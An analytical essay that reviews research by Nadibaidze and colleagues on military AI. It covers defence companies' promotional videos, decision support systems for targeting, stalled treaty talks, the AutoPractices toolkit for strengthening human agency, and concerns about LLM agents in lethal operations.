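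Anduril's Lattice is a program that connects sensors, drones and other systems so that a few people can direct many machines. At the start of its eight-minute video, an executive warns that America is losing its ability to deter other great powers. Aircraft fly over empty seas and mountains, and one group of them hunts a red dot. The narrators promise human supervision, but the only sign of it in the video is an officer working at a laptop.

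Nadibaidze and Vanderborght conclude that the videos present war as clean, precise and controllable, with no deaths, malfunctions or mistakes. They connect this portrayal to "virtuous war", the political theorist James Der Derian's term for violence from a distance that looks nearly bloodless and therefore ethical.

The researchers are clearly right about what the videos leave out, but how much this matters is less clear. Adverts rarely dwell on the harm a product can do, and a general who has been to war already knows that civilians live in cities. The argument depends on the videos changing how viewers think about war, but the researchers did not study viewers and leave audience reactions to future work. The TITAN video can't have won Palantir the 2024 award, because the company released it afterwards, although it had displayed a demonstration truck at a trade show in 2023.

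They also see a mismatch between the companies' talk of deterring war and their pictures of fighting one, but the two may be consistent. A common way to deter an enemy is to convince them they would lose, so a company that believes in deterrence would naturally show its side winning.

The videos also can't show how well either system performs in battle. An advert without errors doesn't prove that the system makes none, or that it makes many. Judging that would require test results from bad conditions and records of whom the strikes killed. The figures on how often Maven recognises a tank are more useful here than the videos.

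### Two imperatives, and the companies' answer

In their November 2025 essay *Demonstrating the Future of War*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze identify two claims behind this marketing. The strategic claim is that Western armies must adopt AI quickly and in large quantities or lose the next war. The moral claim is that democracies have a duty to lead in military AI, because authoritarian states will otherwise lead without the same scruples.

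The essay warns of four consequences. Governments may prioritise funding for fast experiments over safety and usefulness. Staff may let software make the judgements that the laws of war require people to make. Violence may become more systematic, with humans present but not really restraining it. Companies that say they are defending democracy may weaken it by disrupting the procedures for buying weapons and reducing public scrutiny.

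The essay is less careful than the 2024 review in one respect. It treats the destruction in Gaza as showing that AI gave Israel more potent means of surveillance and killing rather than tools of precision. But an army with precise tools can still choose to destroy a great deal. In the review, Nadibaidze and her co-authors had argued that the destruction did not result from the tools' outputs or technical characteristics, and that doctrine, institutions and the way people used the systems mattered.

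The companies also argue that AI-driven systems can deter war, and the essay doesn't really answer this argument. In a TED talk in April 2025, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, imagined a Chinese surprise attack on Taiwan that the United States fails to stop because it has too few weapons. He argued that large fleets of AI-driven systems would prevent the war by showing China that America could win. He also said that AI increases precision and reduces harm to civilians. Karp makes a similar claim about deterrence and has called companies like his "the peace activists".

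Luckey went further in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford. He said that people who worry about mistakes are usually thinking of chatbots, which can behave unpredictably. Engineers, he said, can build fighter jet software that responds the same way every time. He would bet his life that the software would never confuse a destroyer with a fishing boat, because a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are so distinctive. He also told the audience to take his words with "a pound of salt", since he makes his money from arms.

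He may well be right about the destroyer, but it is an unusually easy case. A member of an armed group can look exactly like his neighbour, and no sensor can detect membership. Software that responds consistently can also keep repeating a mistake.

The argument about deterrence is much harder to dismiss. If these weapons would prevent a war over Taiwan, refusing to build them could lead to an enormous number of deaths. Nadibaidze and Vanderborght criticise how companies use this argument, but they don't try to work out whether it is true. Even if it is, it is a reason to have systems that work and to test them thoroughly, but it doesn't justify approving a human target in 20 seconds.

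### Are the risks manageable, and are they the same for every system?

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, share many of Nadibaidze's worries, including automation bias, poor data and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions, but they are more optimistic about what commanders can do. They also distinguish predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack good models and direct observations.

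CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where staff may use a system, and that operators involved in lethal missions pass an exam. Units would need regular certification, an officer responsible for AI, and records of errors and harm. These measures are mostly compatible with what Nadibaidze wants, and the two differ mainly in emphasis. CSET asks how to use the systems well, while she and her colleagues also ask which tasks armies should never give to software. CSET's measures would probably help an army that wants to be careful. They would help much less in an army whose leaders demand hundreds of targets a day, because even well-trained analysts need time to apply their training.

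Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Stop Saying "AI"*, that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, ethnic bias is a serious worry with facial recognition software, but much less so with software that transcribes and summarises Russian radio traffic. That software might instead misread a local expression. They think systems that recommend targets raise a special concern, because staff can hand over to them the decision about who lives or dies. They put both Lavender and TITAN in this group, but note that little is known about exactly what TITAN does.

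It is fair to challenge Nadibaidze's work for grouping very different systems together. The 2024 review covers both Kropyva, which helps gunners aim, and Lavender, which scored people as potential targets, and we can infer very little about one from a finding about the other. She and her co-authors partly anticipated this problem by sorting systems by function and observing that the risks depend on the task. But readers could still easily take their broad warnings about "AI DSS" to apply equally to everything in the category.

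She has a partial reply, which is that the categories overlap in use. One system's analysis becomes the next one's input, as when Where's Daddy reportedly tracked people whom other software had put on a list. Wood and colleagues themselves accept that a system for processing intelligence can make the same mistakes as one that nominates targets. It makes sense to judge each program separately, as they propose, but someone also has to check what happens when an army connects the programs.

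## What does she think should be done, and how has she tried to influence policy?

Nadibaidze's proposals have moved from agreements between states towards the everyday work of the people who design, buy and use military AI. She thinks a global treaty is unlikely any time soon. She and Bode have prepared a toolkit of practices that armed forces and companies could adopt without waiting for one.

### From a European commitment to "responsible AI"

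In a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she proposed a commitment on weaponised AI through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE has 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States, and its commitments are political rather than legal. Russia takes part as an equal and the organization deals with security, which should suit Moscow if her account of its motives is right. But the OSCE works by consensus, and at the UN Russia opposed even a voluntary code of conduct. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made an agreement even less likely.

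Nadibaidze based a post for Opinio Juris on a panel about regulation at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. She wrote that the debate was gradually expanding from autonomous weapons towards "responsible AI". As she later explained to Marijan, this approach puts legally non-binding principles and standards ahead of arms control. States commit to less under it than under a treaty, but it can also cover decision support systems.

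She returned to Opinio Juris to write about the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In the pact, states promise to keep assessing the risks of military AI, but this promise doesn't oblige them to limit anything.

### Was she right about a treaty?

In 2025 Nadibaidze told Marijan that the chance of a new legally binding instrument was "slim" unless a smaller group of states adopted one among themselves. They might do so through the UN General Assembly, but she expected that to take years, judging by the treaty banning nuclear weapons. She thought political declarations, standards and guides to good practice were more realistic in the short term.

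She has been right about the CCW so far. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to start them at the November review conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference opened on 16 November and overran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November.

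According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Friday night the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three they had been removed. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for legal rules, and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, though the final wording isn't in dispute.

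Her expectations for voluntary agreements look a little too hopeful. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. If the leading military powers won't sign even a list of principles, their dislike of binding law isn't the only obstacle.

The remaining option is a treaty among a smaller group of states. Løvold also thinks that states serious about legal rules must now look outside the CCW. States did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, after CCW members failed to agree on one. But Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they feel threatened. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons either. A treaty on autonomous weapons without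 the main producers might still make the weapons less respectable, but it would mostly bind countries that were never going to build many of them.

### Why "agency" instead of "control"?

Nadibaidze, Bode and Blanchard wrote about this change of terms in a 2025 preprint, *From Human Control to Human Agency in the Debate about Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Bode (2026) explained the reasons for it at a UN meeting in Geneva in June. A person can appear to perform important legal and ethical functions without having the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Bode calls this "nominal" human control, and says it can occur even when a human is present as a system is used.

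The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), the toolkit that Nadibaidze and Bode prepared, spells out the three capacities that together make up human agency:

1. to understand a system and reasonably foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in the relevant context;
2. to deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

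The analyst with 20 seconds to approve a name on a target list can press "reject", which is the third capacity, but doesn't have enough time to exercise the first two. By this definition the analyst has very little agency, even though an army could truthfully say that a human made the decision.

Many people who call for "meaningful" control already want the person to have enough time and information, so the definition partly restates their view. Its main advantage is that it gives an inspector three fairly concrete things to check. It also applies to everyone who works on a system, including designers, testers and procurement officials, whereas arguments about control tend to focus on the operator.

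The definition is so broad that a government could claim it matters little if nobody thought carefully about a strike, because its engineers had exercised plenty of agency years earlier. Nadibaidze and her colleagues clearly don't want this, since they treat early decisions as support for the person who makes the final one. But the definition doesn't specify how much agency is enough, or whether more at one stage can make up for less at another.

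In the journal article *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue for looking at concerns that arise across a system's whole lifecycle. For example, if developers train a system on data from one region, an operator elsewhere may get bad suggestions and have no way of knowing why. States had already produced several overlapping lists of principles, but someone still had to spell out what those principles mean in practice.

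### The AutoPractices toolkit

The toolkit came out in January 2026. Its team consulted 49 people with political, technical, legal, military and civil society backgrounds. Between October 2024 and March 2025 the team sent out a survey of eight optional, open questions, and it also held interviews. It used the answers to draw up a "map of practices", which participants discussed at two workshops, one online in May 2025 and one in Odense in June. The 21 workshop participants then commented on a draft.

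The result is 54 sets of practices. Most belong to one of nine stages in a system's life, from before development to review, reuse or retirement, and five further sets apply throughout. The nine-stage model comes from a research group at the engineering body IEEE. Nadibaidze and Bode acknowledge that many of the practices are ordinary military good sense. They group the practices under four recommendations.

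The first is to set boundaries early, such as where a system may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. This includes deciding where not to use AI at all. The second is to keep information moving between users and developers, so that an operator who notices a fault can get it fixed. The toolkit suggests recording what happens during use, as an aircraft's black box does. The third is to train everyone involved, including senior commanders, both on the system and on how people tend to behave around it. The last is for each organisation to make its own plan for implementing the practices.

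Some of the more specific proposals are also the most useful. Interfaces could show which data made something a target. Several operators could review a decision, or commanders could deliberately slow the pace. Buyers should arrange independent tests rather than rely on a vendor's claims, which matters given how Palantir and Anduril advertise their products.

Nadibaidze and Bode label each of the toolkit's 54 practices by the capacities it supports. They label 42 as helping people to understand a system, 41 as helping them to deliberate, and only 27 as helping them to act. None of the seven practices in the training stage is among those 27. The toolkit therefore does more to inform people than to give them power. For example, an analyst may understand a system's faults but still have a commander who wants 80 targets an hour.

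### A choice about underwater drones

At the workshops, participants worked through a scenario that the AutoPractices researcher Ariel Conn and Bode had written for the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. In it, a navy is developing a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles that track, identify and classify possible targets. When a vehicle meets an object it can't identify, it requests instructions from the operator. What should happen next if the operator recognises the object as harmless?

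Under option A, the operator can set the swarm to treat this object as harmless from then on, and the vehicles stop sending queries about it. The swarm's error rate may therefore change during the mission. Under option B, the operator can record that the object is harmless but can't change how the swarm behaves. Any change has to be tested first, so the error rate stays fixed during operations.

| Capacity | A: operator updates the swarm | B: changes wait for testing |
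|---|---|---|
| Understand and foresee | Weaker, because the swarm no longer behaves as it did in tests | Stronger, because its tested behaviour stays the same |
| Deliberate in time | Fewer interruptions, but no second look at similar objects | A fresh look each time, but repeated questions may tire the operator |
| Act to affect use | Stronger, because the decision takes effect at once | Weaker, because the operator can't correct the swarm's logic |

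Option A gives the operator the most immediate power, which also makes it dangerous. If the operator marks a drifting container as harmless, an enemy could hide a weapon in a similar one. The next operator on shift may not know that the swarm no longer sends questions about such containers. Option B avoids this, but after the fiftieth question about the same kind of container, the operator may be clicking "harmless" without looking.

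B seems the better choice for a system that helps select targets, and it fits the toolkit's advice to retest systems after updates and add safeguards for those that keep learning in use. A navy could reduce B's main drawback by letting operators mute questions about a particular object until the mission ends. But the definition alone doesn't settle the choice, because it requires all three capacities and gives no guidance on what to do when strengthening one weakens another.

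### Would the toolkit change what armed forces do?

The obvious objection to Nadibaidze and Bode's approach is that nobody has to follow it. They keep the practices separate from legal duties and say the approach complements rules agreed between states. Drawing on the AutoNorms theory, they reply that better routines might make a strong human role seem normal, if routine use of air defence systems could do the same for a weak one. An armed force can also turn a voluntary practice into an order, a training requirement or a contract condition.

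This is a reasonable answer, but the theory also gives reason for pessimism. Armies at war develop routines much faster than researchers can spread good advice, and they are nearly always under pressure to act quickly. The toolkit also depends on people acting in good faith. It would do little about an army whose leaders have chosen to accept far more civilian deaths, although the records it recommends might later help a court.

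The evidence also has problems. The team chose participants for their expertise, so they don't represent armed forces in general. The survey gave them the definition of human agency and asked how to strengthen it, so it is not very surprising that Nadibaidze and Bode found "a consensus" for strengthening it. An officer who thinks that human deliberation mostly slows things down had little reason to take part. The toolkit also doesn't report how many people supported each practice, or who disagreed.

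The aim was to collect good ideas about testing software, so it made sense to ask people who know about it rather than seek a representative sample. One of the participants was Jack Shanahan, the retired American general who ran Project Maven in its early years. The method is fine for producing a list of promising practices, but it can't show that they work.

An army with a small budget can't adopt all 54 practices, and researchers would need to measure their effects to learn which matter most. They could give officers the same set of target recommendations, some deliberately wrong, vary the time allowed or the screen design, and count how many errors each group caught. Nobody will know which practices matter most until someone runs such tests on military systems. Nadibaidze and Bode point armed forces towards research on human-computer interaction in fields such as healthcare and transport,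 which would be a good place to start.

The toolkit also deliberately covers both autonomous weapons and decision support, so it is open to Wood and colleagues' complaint that advice about "AI" in general often fits particular systems badly. Nadibaidze and Bode leave each organisation to adapt the practices, which is realistic but also lets an organisation pick the easy ones.

Bode presented two of the toolkit's proposals, on feedback and documentation, to diplomats at the June meeting in Geneva. Bode pointed out that the CCW expert group's 2026 draft lists measures to put human judgement and control into practice. She read these measures as an attempt to prevent nominal control, though the draft doesn't state that purpose. If the draft ever becomes binding, some of the thinking behind the toolkit could become law, although the draft may not have drawn on the project.

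### Must a human be in control at the time?

Some scholars doubt that a person must be able to control a weapon while it operates. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which people would set out beforehand what a system may do and take responsibility for it. These could matter when events move too fast for anyone to follow. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a separate paper, also prefers "command" to "control", and argues that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them so tightly that their autonomy has little practical use.

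Nadibaidze's framework can accommodate much of this, because the toolkit's first recommendation is about limits that people set in advance. Soldiers already use weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells, but a shell goes roughly where the gunner aims it. An autonomous weapon may choose its target an hour after launch, when a school bus has driven into the area. The laws of war require those in charge to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, and they can't do that if nobody is watching or able to intervene.

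Advance directives therefore seem most defensible where the surroundings are simple and change little, as with a system that defends a ship against missiles in open water, and much harder to justify in a city. The three capacities help explain the difference, since the person giving the order can foresee events at sea far better than in a crowded street.

### What about AI agents?

Nadibaidze and Bode based the toolkit on technology available when they consulted people, and they acknowledge that AI agents, which can act without direct human guidance, will probably require changes to some practices. Those changes may already be necessary, since an American defence strategy from January 2026, cited by Davidovic (2026) in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

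Davidovic imagines a commander who tells an AI agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find the right one. The agent decides which sensors to use, which reports to trust and what to look for. It detects a little blue in images from three cameras, which matches the hostage's clothes, and names the most likely truck. A human may still approve whatever happens next, but the agent has already done most of the interpretation. Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use agents based on large language models to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

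Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have gone with such uses, and an agent that explains its reasoning might be easier to question than an older system that only gives a score. But the argument is a serious problem for one of the toolkit's main safeguards, having people cross-check a system's outputs against other intelligence. That works best when there is a single output and the other intelligence is independent of it. An agent may make hundreds of small choices before it answers, and may also have selected the intelligence a person would use to check it.

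The advice to set boundaries early is more convincing, because an armed force can decide which tasks not to give an agent before buying it. It could let the agent collect and sort evidence but leave the choice of targets to people. Davidovic would limit the agent at an earlier stage, on the grounds that sorting the evidence already influences what looks suspicious.
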